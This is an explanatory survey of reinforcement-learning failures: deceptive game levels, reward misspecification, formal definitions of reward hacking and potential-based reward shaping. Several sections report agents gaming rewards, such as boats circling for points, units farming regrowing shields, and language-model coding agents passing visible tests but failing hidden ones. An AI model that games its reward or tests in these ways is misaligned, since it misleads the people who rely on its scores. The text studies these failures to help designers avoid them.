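In a *generality trap*, a rule that has worked many times stops working. In the game WaferThinMints, each mint is worth a point, but the tenth kills the player. A program that simulates its next move will predict the death, but one that has learned from the first nine mints that mints are good, and no longer simulates eating them, will eat the tenth.

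### How the planning programs did

Anderson and colleagues ran 36 programs ten times on each of 11 levels, for 360 runs per level. For each level they defined "rational" play, usually as winning with at least a certain score. The programs met that standard in 235 runs of WaferThinMints, 116 of the first DeceptiCoins level, 14 of SisterSaviour and only 4 of the first DeceptiZelda level. SisterSaviour gives 2 points for killing a hostage and 1 for rescuing one, but only a player who has rescued all three hostages can defeat the enemies, which are worth 14 points.

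Every program had at least 3 levels, out of 11, on which it never played rationally, and the programs' strengths varied oddly. Catlinux4 invested successfully in all ten runs of a game called Invest but never played rationally on any other level. Greedy Search took the better path in all ten runs of the first DeceptiCoins level, even though that level is a greedy trap.

The three categories therefore describe the games better than they predict which programs will fail. Genetic algorithms, which build new plans by altering the best old ones, depend on smoothness, so DeceptiZelda ought to be especially hard for them. In a second round of runs, they did better at it than most other methods, but still succeeded only a handful of times. The results for the generality trap fit the prediction somewhat better. Two otherwise reasonable programs, bladerunner and AtheneAI, failed all ten runs of WaferThinMints,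 and Anderson and colleagues suspect, based on the scores, that both form general rules about objects.

Whether some of these results count as failures also depends on how success is defined. When the researchers added an exit to WaferThinMints, the number of programs that ever collected the full nine points fell from 26 to 8, because most programs took the exit and won immediately. That is a mistake if the score matters most, but not if winning does. DeceptiCoins has the same ambiguity, since both of its paths lead to a win.

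The ranking gives only modest support to the earlier suggestion that sophisticated programs can be more vulnerable. IceLab, which had never placed above tenth in the official competition, came first. But of the six programs that usually reached the official top five, five finished in the top nine here, and simple search methods took most of the bottom places. The ranking is also rough because it counts the levels on which a program played rationally at least once, so MH2015 came third with 31 rational runs out of 110, while YBCriber came eighth with 55.

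### A learning program in the same games

A program that learns from experience might do better, since it can find out over many runs where each path leads. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested this with A2C, a widely used algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. A2C saw only the screen pixels and had no forward model. In each environment, the researchers trained five agents from different random starts for five million frames each, and compared them with six planning programs. They ran every program about 150 times per game. The table gives the average scores.

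| Game | A2C | aStar | greedySearch | sampleMCTS | NovelTS | Return42 | YBCriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | 5.0 | 3.36 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | 3.79 | 3.54 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 | 392.73 | 298.51 | 329.73 | 300.73 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 17.53 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 190.12 | 10.91 |
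| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 1.92 | −5.15 | 5.73 | 8.75 | −2.66 | 5.2 |

No program was best in every game. YBCriber had the highest or joint highest score on every DeceptiCoins level, but Return42 was far ahead in Invest, aStar in Flower and NovelTS in WaferThinMints.

The three DeceptiCoins levels pose the same choice on increasingly large maps. A2C learned the better path on the first level. On the second, learning took several times longer, and A2C's average of 3.79, compared with YBCriber's 4.0, suggests that it chose the better path in most runs but not all. On the third, it settled on the worse path.

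The size of the map matters because an untrained agent moves more or less at random. It starts next to the easy path, so it usually wanders in, the wall closes, and it collects a coin or two on the way out. From these runs it learns that going left earns reward. To find the better path, it would have to pass up a known reward and then walk a long way without getting lost, which becomes less likely as the map grows. The agent therefore stops exploring before it has anything to compare the early reward with. A human player sees the level as one choice between two paths, but A2C has to make that choice over many separate moves.

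The game Flower tests an agent's patience. A seed is worth nothing at first but grows into a flower worth 10 points. When the agent collects it, a new seed starts to grow. A2C's score rose early in training and then dropped sharply, because the agent had learned a circuit through all the flowers and kept getting faster at it, until the flowers no longer had time to grow.

Frequent visits probably lose points because the flowers grow in stages. If a flower's value rose steadily from zero, frequent visits would earn as much in total as rare ones. But suppose a seed is worth nothing for 10 steps and 4 points after that. An agent that returns every 12 steps earns 4 points per visit, and one that returns every 8 steps earns nothing. A2C learned the value of collecting flowers while it was still slow. Once it was fast, it picked them too early and no longer had recent evidence that waiting earned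 more points. Bontrager and colleagues point out that a clumsy planner can do well here for the wrong reason, because it leaves the flowers alone for longer.

In Invest, the player collects a few coins and can then hand points to three bankers, who later return more:

| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in steps | Profit per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 0.067 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 0.133 |
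| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 0.056 |

The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible. At the start of training, A2C bumped into the bankers by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid them, because touching one brought an immediate loss and the repayment came much later, when the agent was doing something else. It gave up the blue banker first, then the red and finally the green. Later it went back to investing, but only with the green banker, who has the shortest delay. It never learned to use the red banker, who pays twice as much per step.

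All five agents also learned to run to a far corner after paying the green banker and wait there until the banker reappeared, although standing next to the banker would have let them reinvest sooner. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which received food at regular intervals whatever they did and developed elaborate rituals, as if the rituals produced the food. If the comparison holds, the agents credited the corner with a reward that came from the investment. But the researchers also noticed that the trip took about as long as the repayment, so the agents may have used it as a clock. Unlike a superstition, a clock is useful to an agent that can't otherwise tell how much time has passed. Changing the delay while keeping the map the same would help to separate the two explanations.

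WaferThinMints gave A2C its worst result relative to the planners. This version of the game takes away 20 points when the player dies, and a waiter keeps putting down new mints, which sometimes trap the player. A run that ends with a tenth mint scores about −11, and A2C averaged −6.21, so it must have died in more than half of its runs. It rushed to the first mints, which reliably gave points, and then tried to avoid the rest until they trapped it. A better player would wait and eat most of its mints near the end. The only visible sign that mints have become dangerous is a small green bar on the player's character, and it is unclear whether A2C learned to use it.

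These results don't show how often such traps occur in ordinary games. Bontrager and colleagues designed the games around the algorithms and did not tune the algorithms to play them, leaving A2C on its default settings. A2C dates from 2016, and they thought newer variants might already solve these games. Short training is less of a concern for most of the games, because in trial runs of up to 20 million frames the agents usually settled on a strategy within two million. More of the same training would probably not have got A2C onto the better path in the third DeceptiCoins level, but it might have helped in WaferThinMints, where the agent was still improving when training stopped.

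### Do the traps still work on language models?

Language models have since played several of the same games. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, gave GPT-4o-mini the rules and current state of 118 games from the framework, but no memory of earlier steps. It won 60% of its DeceptiCoins runs, all of its DeceptiZelda and Flower runs, half of its SisterSaviour runs and none of its Invest runs. Across all the games it won only about 10%, so most of the deceptive ones were comparatively easy for it to win.

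But an agent can fall into the trap and still win, since both paths win in DeceptiCoins and the quick exit also wins in DeceptiZelda. The newer models in the study, such as Gemini 3 Flash, played only six ordinary games.

An agent can also lose for reasons other than the trap. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on three new GVGAI games. In the simplest, which only required walking through a maze to an exit, the models won about a third of their runs. They were also poor at reporting their position on the map. A model that can't find its way to an exit may miss the better path in DeceptiCoins even if the nearby coins have no effect on it.

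In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a similar task, a small grid game called Whisky Gold. Drinking whisky in the game earns a little reward but makes most later moves random. Four models, including GPT-5-mini, came close to the maximum score. However, the prompts didn't describe the rewards, so the models may have headed for the goal without knowing that the whisky was worth anything.

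The temptation was clearer in a version of the marshmallow test, an experiment in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) asked agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite every simulated minute whether they would eat or wait. Eating earned 1 point and waiting to the end earned 2. About 76% waited, and roughly half of the others ate at the first opportunity. But the researchers had told many agents to act as a child or as someone who craved sweets. When they removed the ages and cravings, nearly all the agents waited, so most of the early eating came from the roles rather than from a general preference for the earlier reward.

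Traps work better when a model judges each step separately. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer questions by following links through a network of facts. They added links that looked best at the first step but led away from the answer, and the model often took them. The first step largely decided the outcome. The search methods they compared did equally well when forced to start with a correct step, and all failed when forced to start with the trap.

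Much stronger models can still make this mistake when they have to discover the rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 new text games with hidden rules. In a game about running a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 had worked out which rooms were dangerous for which guests, but it still assigned rooms one guest at a time without planning ahead, until a later guest had nowhere safe to stay. In the next episode it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. A greedy trap is much less effective when the player can see the result and try again, provided the player keeps looking for alternatives. In a separate run of a game about making gems, Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible and kept repeating the recipes it knew. These are individual runs, so they show that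 the mistake still happens but not how often.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) gives more systematic evidence of early commitment. Its agents chose between two helpers 50 times. In most runs they settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that helper was the worse one.

The closest recent parallel to A2C comes from models trained by reward on the game itself. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on Island Navigation, in which the agent loses a point per step and has to reach a goal without entering the water. Entering the water ends the run. The three smaller models learned to walk straight into it. They seem to have mistaken water for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because an agent that drowns quickly loses fewer points than one that wanders for a long time. Reaching the goal would have earned far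 more, and the largest model learned to do so in one training run. The reward therefore misled most of these models, although larger models without this training had nearly solved the game.

Their Boat Race result looks similar but probably has a different cause. The agent is supposed to complete laps of a small track and gets a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single tile, and the two largest earned about 22 points a run this way. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without training on the game, completed laps almost perfectly and earned about 24. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the trained models' behavior to a failure of exploration. But switching to laps would have gained the two largest trained models only about two points, so the reward itself is a large part of the problem.

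## What happens when the highest score is not success?

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with this score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

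An agent with unlimited foresight would also have chosen to circle in the lagoon. According to OpenAI, circling earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course in the normal way. At best, the agent might have circled as long as possible and then crossed the finishing line, if the rules left time for that. The designers wanted a fast race, so the reward was misspecified either way.

### Why the layout matters

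The researchers had assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, think the agent would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had lacked a lagoon. They conclude that judging a reward function requires looking at the whole environment.

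A small change in how quickly targets reappear can determine whether circling the lagoon scores more than following the course, even if the reward for each target stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the course takes 90 seconds and has 30 targets worth one point each, while a lap of the lagoon takes 7 seconds and hits three targets. Following the course earns 30 points, and circling for the same time earns about 38. If the targets took 10 seconds to reappear, each scoring lap would also take 10 seconds, and circling would earn only 27 points.

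Removing the clock from the invented Mario level had the same effect, because the agent could then collect reappearing coins forever. The same reward can therefore work on one level and fail on the next.

### NetHack agents that stayed near the entrance

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player descends through about 50 dungeon levels, finds an amulet and climbs back out. A player who dies must start over. Programs win so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which increases with kills, gold and depth. Dharna and colleagues report that in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition for programs, many high scorers "camped" on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper.

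Here the foresight test gives a different answer, which is that the score was misleading rather than misspecified. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers ranked programs by number of wins, then by median score and then by mean score. No program came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. The best program had a median of 5,300. A winning run needs at least 12,200 points, and winning runs by human players average 6.98 million. An ideal agent would therefore have tried to win, because a win counted first in the ranking and was worth far more points than camping.

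The highest possible NetHack score may not come from a winning run, which matters for an agent trained on the score alone. Some expert players even try to win with as few points as possible.

The competition's use of the median score also encouraged caution. Each run started with a different type of character, some much weaker than others. A few high-scoring runs with strong characters barely raise a median, so programs gained more by keeping the weak ones alive. Hambro and colleagues found that some programs deliberately stayed on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous, and that some ended a run once they had reached a certain score. Staying near the entrance probably also explains why so many characters starved, since a player who doesn't explore runs out of food.

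The three best programs followed hand-written rules, so any camping they did was their programmers' choice and not learned behaviour. The winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). This camping prepared the character for the lower levels. It would have been a failure only if the program had been able to survive further down and still stayed where it was.

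Researchers still use the score as a reward, but some no longer rely on it to measure success. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents on changes in the score but measures their progress separately, because a higher score does not always mean the agent is closer to winning.

### Enemy shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The agents share a reward for the damage they deal, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning. Some enemy units have shields that grow back if nobody hits them for a while, and the reward counted damage to shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's creators, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let an enemy's shield recover when they could have killed the enemy, then damage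 the shield again for more reward.

An agent with unlimited foresight would probably exploit the shields too, but it might still win, because the 200 points for winning remain available while it waits. If the battle has a time limit, the ideal team damages the shields for as long as it can while leaving just enough time to win, although the designers wanted a quick victory. A team that is still damaging the shields when time runs out has made an additional mistake, because it has given up the 200 points.

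Without a time limit, the result depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, delaying a 200-point bonus by one step lowers its discounted value by about 2 points. If the team earns clearly more than that per step from the shields, waiting yields a higher return, and a team that maximizes discounted reward never wins.

Samvelyan gives no figures for how often this happened. In the benchmark's published results, two of the learning methods won 87% and 91% of their battles against five shielded enemies, so the loophole did not always prevent winning, though the designers may have fixed it before these results were produced.

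Rewarding only victory did not solve the problem either. In early experiments without the rewards for damage, agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's own computer player then took over and fought the battle quite competently. Winning still earned the highest reward, but the researchers wanted the agents to learn to fight. They fixed this by changing how the boundary worked, without changing the reward.

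### When can two rewards disagree?

A designer would like to know in advance whether a proxy reward can lead to this kind of trouble. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let R₁ be the true reward, which expresses the designer's goal, and R₂ the proxy. J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected returns of a policy π under each of them. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

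J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, meaning that switching to a policy with a higher proxy return either raises the true return or leaves it unchanged.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair of proxy and true reward is unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. Omitting rooms from the proxy is safe here only if together they don't matter more than any room it includes.

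The main theorem is much less encouraging because it shows that if the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can involve chance, a pair of rewards is unhackable in only two cases. Either one of the rewards is constant, meaning every policy earns the same return, or the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case. A proxy is useless if it is constant, and if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, it does not simplify anything.

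The Mario level with the clock shows why chance makes such a difference. Suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the flag and 0 otherwise, while the proxy gives 1 per coin and 20 for the flag. Collecting coins until time runs out has a proxy return of 20 and a true return of 0. An agent that finishes in the best way in half its runs and stands still in the others has an average proxy return of 14 and an average true return of 0.5, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. A bigger flag reward doesn't solve the problem. Even with a flag reward of 1,000, an agent that finishes in only 1% of its runs has an average proxy return of about 10, which is still less than 20.

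The general proof relies on the return being a weighted sum. Each reward is multiplied by how often the policy takes the corresponding action in the corresponding situation, with later visits discounted, and the results are added up. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and the return increases as the policy moves in that direction. If two reward functions point in different directions, there is always a small move that raises one return and lowers the other. The agent can make that move when every small change of policy is allowed.

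Skalse and colleagues proved that the theorem still holds if a designer ignores all policies except those within a fixed distance of the best proxy return, however small that distance is. A designer might do this because training should not end with a policy whose proxy return is poor. The theorem also holds for policies that nearly always choose the same action in the same situation. It holds in both cases because the remaining policies leave room for small changes in every direction.

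A finite set of policies is different because the harmful move may lead to a policy outside the set. If Mario can only choose between fixed plans and the flag pays 20, every plan that finishes earns at least 20, and every other plan earns at most 20. The proxy never reverses the true order of two plans, so the pair is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies, including the set of all policies that don't involve chance, has a non-constant proxy of this kind whose ranking differs from the true one.

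*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a detail of this second result, which holds only if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that ranks one above the other must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

The designer may not have found a suitable proxy even if one exists. Training will not necessarily go wrong if a pair is hackable. For example, the Mario proxy with a flag reward of 20 is hackable over stochastic policies, yet the plan with the highest proxy return reaches the flag. Skalse and colleagues make the same point and call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only misranked behaviour is one that training would hardly ever find, such as a robot solving climate change while it learns to wash dishes.

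*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also considers the definition too restrictive and instead compares the trained policy with a reference policy, such as one already in use. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises the idea, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference is a Mario agent that reaches the flag in half its runs. A flag reward of 10 leads to hacking, because the best policy under the proxy never finishes, while a flag reward of 20 does not. These results agree with the foresight test, and the comparison is closer to what a designer usually wants to know.

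### Rewarding a means as if it were the end

Most proxies reward something that tends to lead to success. A designer might reward collecting coins along Mario's route because an agent that collects them is moving towards the flag. The coins are a means of reaching the flag, but an agent trained on this reward learns to treat them as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses how much damage this can do in an environment with only three states.

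| State | True reward | Proxy reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | An agent that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε per step |
| Means | −1 | M/20 | The agent can stay or go on to the goal |
| Goal | M | M | The agent returns to the common state |

The proxy is wrong only about the middle state. Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The agent earns 100 at the goal and loses 1 on the way, so it averages about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average.

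Under the proxy, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but an agent that stays in the middle state earns 5 at every step. Training on the proxy therefore produces an agent that stays there, one step short of the goal. Its average true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

An error of M/20 is small compared with the reward for the goal, but large compared with the 0.97 per step that the agent can actually earn. With these numbers, the agent gets a higher proxy score by stopping in the middle state once the proxy reward there exceeds about 0.99. The same error would do no harm if ε were above 1/19, because the agent could then return to the goal often enough to justify the trip.

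Marklund and colleagues also measure the error in a more general way, by treating the proxy as a mixture of the true reward and the value of each state. The middle state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is only one step away. In the example, the middle state's value is 97 higher than the common state's, and the goal's is 99 higher. Mixing slightly more than 2% value into the proxy is enough to make the agent stop. They proved that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst result once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

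This is possible when the agent can't return often to the state with the high reward but can return as often as it likes to a state with a high value and a low reward. Mario's coins fit this description if they reappear and the flag ends the run. So do the targets in CoastRunners, which were supposed to lead the boat round the course. In an older case, an agent steering a simulated bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its goal and learned to ride around it.

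The same error can arise when nobody writes the reward by hand. Researchers often show people two clips of an agent's behaviour, ask which is better and train a reward function to predict the answers. People tend to prefer the clip that seems more likely to lead to success, but the usual training method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of such comparisons, the learned reward is the value plus a constant.

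Marklund and colleagues give an example from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state environment, and they doubt that real learned rewards are an exact mixture of reward and value. But the ladder example shows that an agent can get stuck this way without an exact mixture.

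### Do more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more?

An agent can exploit a misspecified reward only if it finds out how. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested whether more capable agents do so more often, using four simulations: motorway traffic, epidemic restrictions, insulin treatment and the Atari game *Riverraid*. The researchers wrote nine misspecified rewards for these tasks and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the accuracy of the observations.

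With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped them on the slip road. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the motorway than on the slip road, but the stopped cars made no progress.

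A designer could easily have missed the problem beforehand. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even where agents exploited the difference between them. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, but still high.

The other four proxies caused no such decline as the networks grew. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

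The count also depends on the choice of true goal. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk further, but the paper counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A patient who cared mainly about health would call it a success.

Later tests, mostly on language models, give mixed results on the effect of capability. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a set of visible tests and then checked their programs with hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The stronger models' scores fell less on the hidden tests, but they still fell. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less exploitation in larger models. Its best combination, a model with 32 billion parameters, an improved reward and clean training data, still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. But in a coding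 environment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), exploitation appeared only above a certain model size.

The results may differ because some exploits are harder than the intended task and others are easier. Only the larger networks found the strategy of keeping cars off the motorway. When the real task is too difficult, a weak programmer writes code that passes the visible tests and little else. Greater ability would make the harder exploits possible and the easier ones unnecessary. This is only a guess, since the studies also differ in many other ways.

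*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, advises against inferring any general effect of scale, because the models also differ in their training, prompts and tasks. Training made a large difference in one comparison it cites. The language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and a related model with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

### When do proxy rewards work?

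Proxies often work, as OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the boat race. The NetHack score generally rises with good play, and four of the nine deliberately faulty proxies above did no harm as networks grew. For some tasks, such as chess, a designer can reward the goal itself, as Van Roy points out in *Reward Learning* (2025). In most other tasks, the designer has to ask how wrong the proxy can be before it matters.

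If every policy's proxy return is within d of its true return, the policy with the highest proxy return has a true return at most 2d below that of the best policy. This is because the proxy may overrate the chosen policy by up to d and underrate the best one by up to d. Since d is the error over a whole run, an error of 0.1 that the agent can collect at every step grows to 10 over 100 steps, while an error of 5 that it can collect only once stays at 5. This is why targets and shields that come back are much more dangerous than a fixed number of coins.

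The bound is sufficient but not necessary. A proxy can be badly wrong about many policies and still work if the policy with the highest proxy return is one the designer wants. In the Mario level with the clock, any flag reward above 12 meets this condition.

Designers can also make a proxy safer by keeping the agent close to behaviour that people have already checked. With a correlated proxy, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. But *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calls this guarantee weak against the worst proxy that fits the definition. The definition also requires the correlation to hold only in states that the reference policy visits. If the reference boat always follows the course, a good correlation doesn't show whether the proxy is reliable in the lagoon.

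The designer can also stop training early. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for when to stop. The rule prevented the true reward from falling in every experiment, but the average loss of reward from stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied methods that use a proxy to select among a model's answers. It proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once as selection gets stronger. The designer therefore has at most one turning point to find, but finding it requires some way to measure the true reward.

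## Can rewards along the way be given without changing the goal?

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports a well-known failure of shaping rewards. The agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. With a shaping reward for getting closer to the goal, it rode in a loop and collected the reward again and again. Part of each loop leads toward the goal and part leads away, so looping increases the agent's total reward whenever the reward for approaching exceeds any penalty for moving away.

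The other case is a football robot that earned reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, as Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. In both cases, the agent could keep earning reward without getting nearer to success. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how a designer can avoid this.

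### Rating situations instead of paying for events

Their method gives every situation s a rating Φ(s), the *potential* of that situation (Φ is the Greek letter phi). The potential might be the number of squares Mario has covered, for example. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. Moving to a much better situation earns extra reward, and moving back costs it.

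Suppose a run passes through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The extra rewards, discounted like all the others, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the last. After T steps, what remains of this "telescoping" sum is

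γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the run starts and not on what the agent does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same holds from any later situation s, where the value of every action falls by Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The original and shaped rewards therefore meet even Skalse and colleagues' strict condition for an unhackable pair, but the shaped reward can give the agent feedback much earlier.

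Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the form is necessary, in a limited sense that Bahrpeyma explains. If a designer assumes nothing about how the environment works or what rewards it already gives, no other kind of extra reward for single moves is guaranteed to be safe. Some other rewards are still harmless in particular environments. For example, if every route to the flag passes through the same three coins and the coins never come back, rewarding the player for collecting them does not make it worthwhile to stay away from the flag.

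### A lap of three targets

Suppose a boat can circle past three targets, A, B and C, and γ is 1. If each target gives a reward of 1, a lap earns 3 and ten laps earn 30. Suppose the designer then replaces these rewards with potentials of 2 at A, 5 at B and 9 at C.

| Move | Targets pay 1 each | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | +3 |
| B to C | +1 | +4 |
| C to A | +1 | −7 |
| Whole lap | +3 | 0 |

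Two of the three moves still earn a reward, but the move back to A takes away exactly as much as they earned. With γ = 0.9, one lap starting at A totals −0.54 and circling forever totals −2. Any other endless route from A also totals −2, so circling has no advantage.

The same change would have stopped the bicycle from gaining reward by riding in loops. If the potential rises as the bicycle gets closer to the goal, riding away loses as much reward as riding back gains. For the football robot, the designer could base the potential on how close the ball is to the opponents' goal. Vibrating beside the ball would then earn nothing unless the ball moved.

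In the invented Mario level, the designer can stop rewarding coins and use Mario's distance from the start, in squares, as the potential. With γ = 1, the agent gains 1 for each step right, loses 1 for each step left, and gets nothing for jumping for coins. It still gets feedback from its first step, as it did with the coins, but the feedback is now about progress toward the flag.

Horizontal position is a poor potential for a level with dead ends. In Sonic's Labyrinth Zone, where the way forward leads left for a while, it would penalize the correct move. The remaining distance along a passable route would work better, although the designer would have to know the route. Nichol and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding Sonic only for getting further right than before. Their reward is also potential-based, except in how it treats discounting and the end of the run, and its potential is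 the furthest point reached so far.

### Why the end of a run needs special treatment

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains when a run ends, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end up. Suppose a Mario level has an exit worth 20 points after 20 squares and a deadly pit after 50 squares. If the potential is the number of squares covered and γ = 1, the agent earns 20 + 20 = 40 by taking the exit and 50 by dying in the pit, so the extra reward has changed the best policy.

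Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that the designer can fix this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every run, wherever it ends. The agent then loses all its progress rewards on the last step, so the potential affects the timing of its rewards but not their total. The exit is worth 20 again and the pit is worth nothing. In the 60-square level with a flag worth 20, an agent that runs straight to the flag earns 59 over its first 59 steps. On the last step it gets 20 for the flag and loses 59, for a total of 20.

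Müller and Kudenko stress that the rule also applies when training cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps. In one of their experiments, the cutoff caused trouble even though they followed the rule. An agent had to cross a grid to the opposite corner, losing a point per step, with at most 250 steps per run. The potential was based on the true distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. To offset the loss per step, the researchers lowered all the potentials by about 20, except at the end of a run, where the potential has to be zero. Ending a run therefore earned the agent about 20 points, whether it had reached the goal or run out of time.

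Some agents solved the task very quickly. Others kept returning to the square where an earlier run had been cut off and did not learn the route within 250,000 training steps. The best policy was still to walk to the goal, and the agents would have found it with unlimited training. Müller and Kudenko expect longer runs to help, because the agent is more likely to reach the goal before the cut-off.

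### An unchanged best policy may still be hard to learn

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the agent will find it, or find it any faster. How much the added rewards help depends largely on the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the true value of each situation, meaning the return that the best policy would get from there. The agent's combined reward is then zero for every correct move and negative for every mistake, so it only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would have little need to train an agent, but a rough estimate of them might still help.

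Even this ideal potential can fail, depending on the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with an agent that keeps a table of estimated values. The agent soon found a good route when all the estimates started at zero, but it did not learn the task within 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or at 1.

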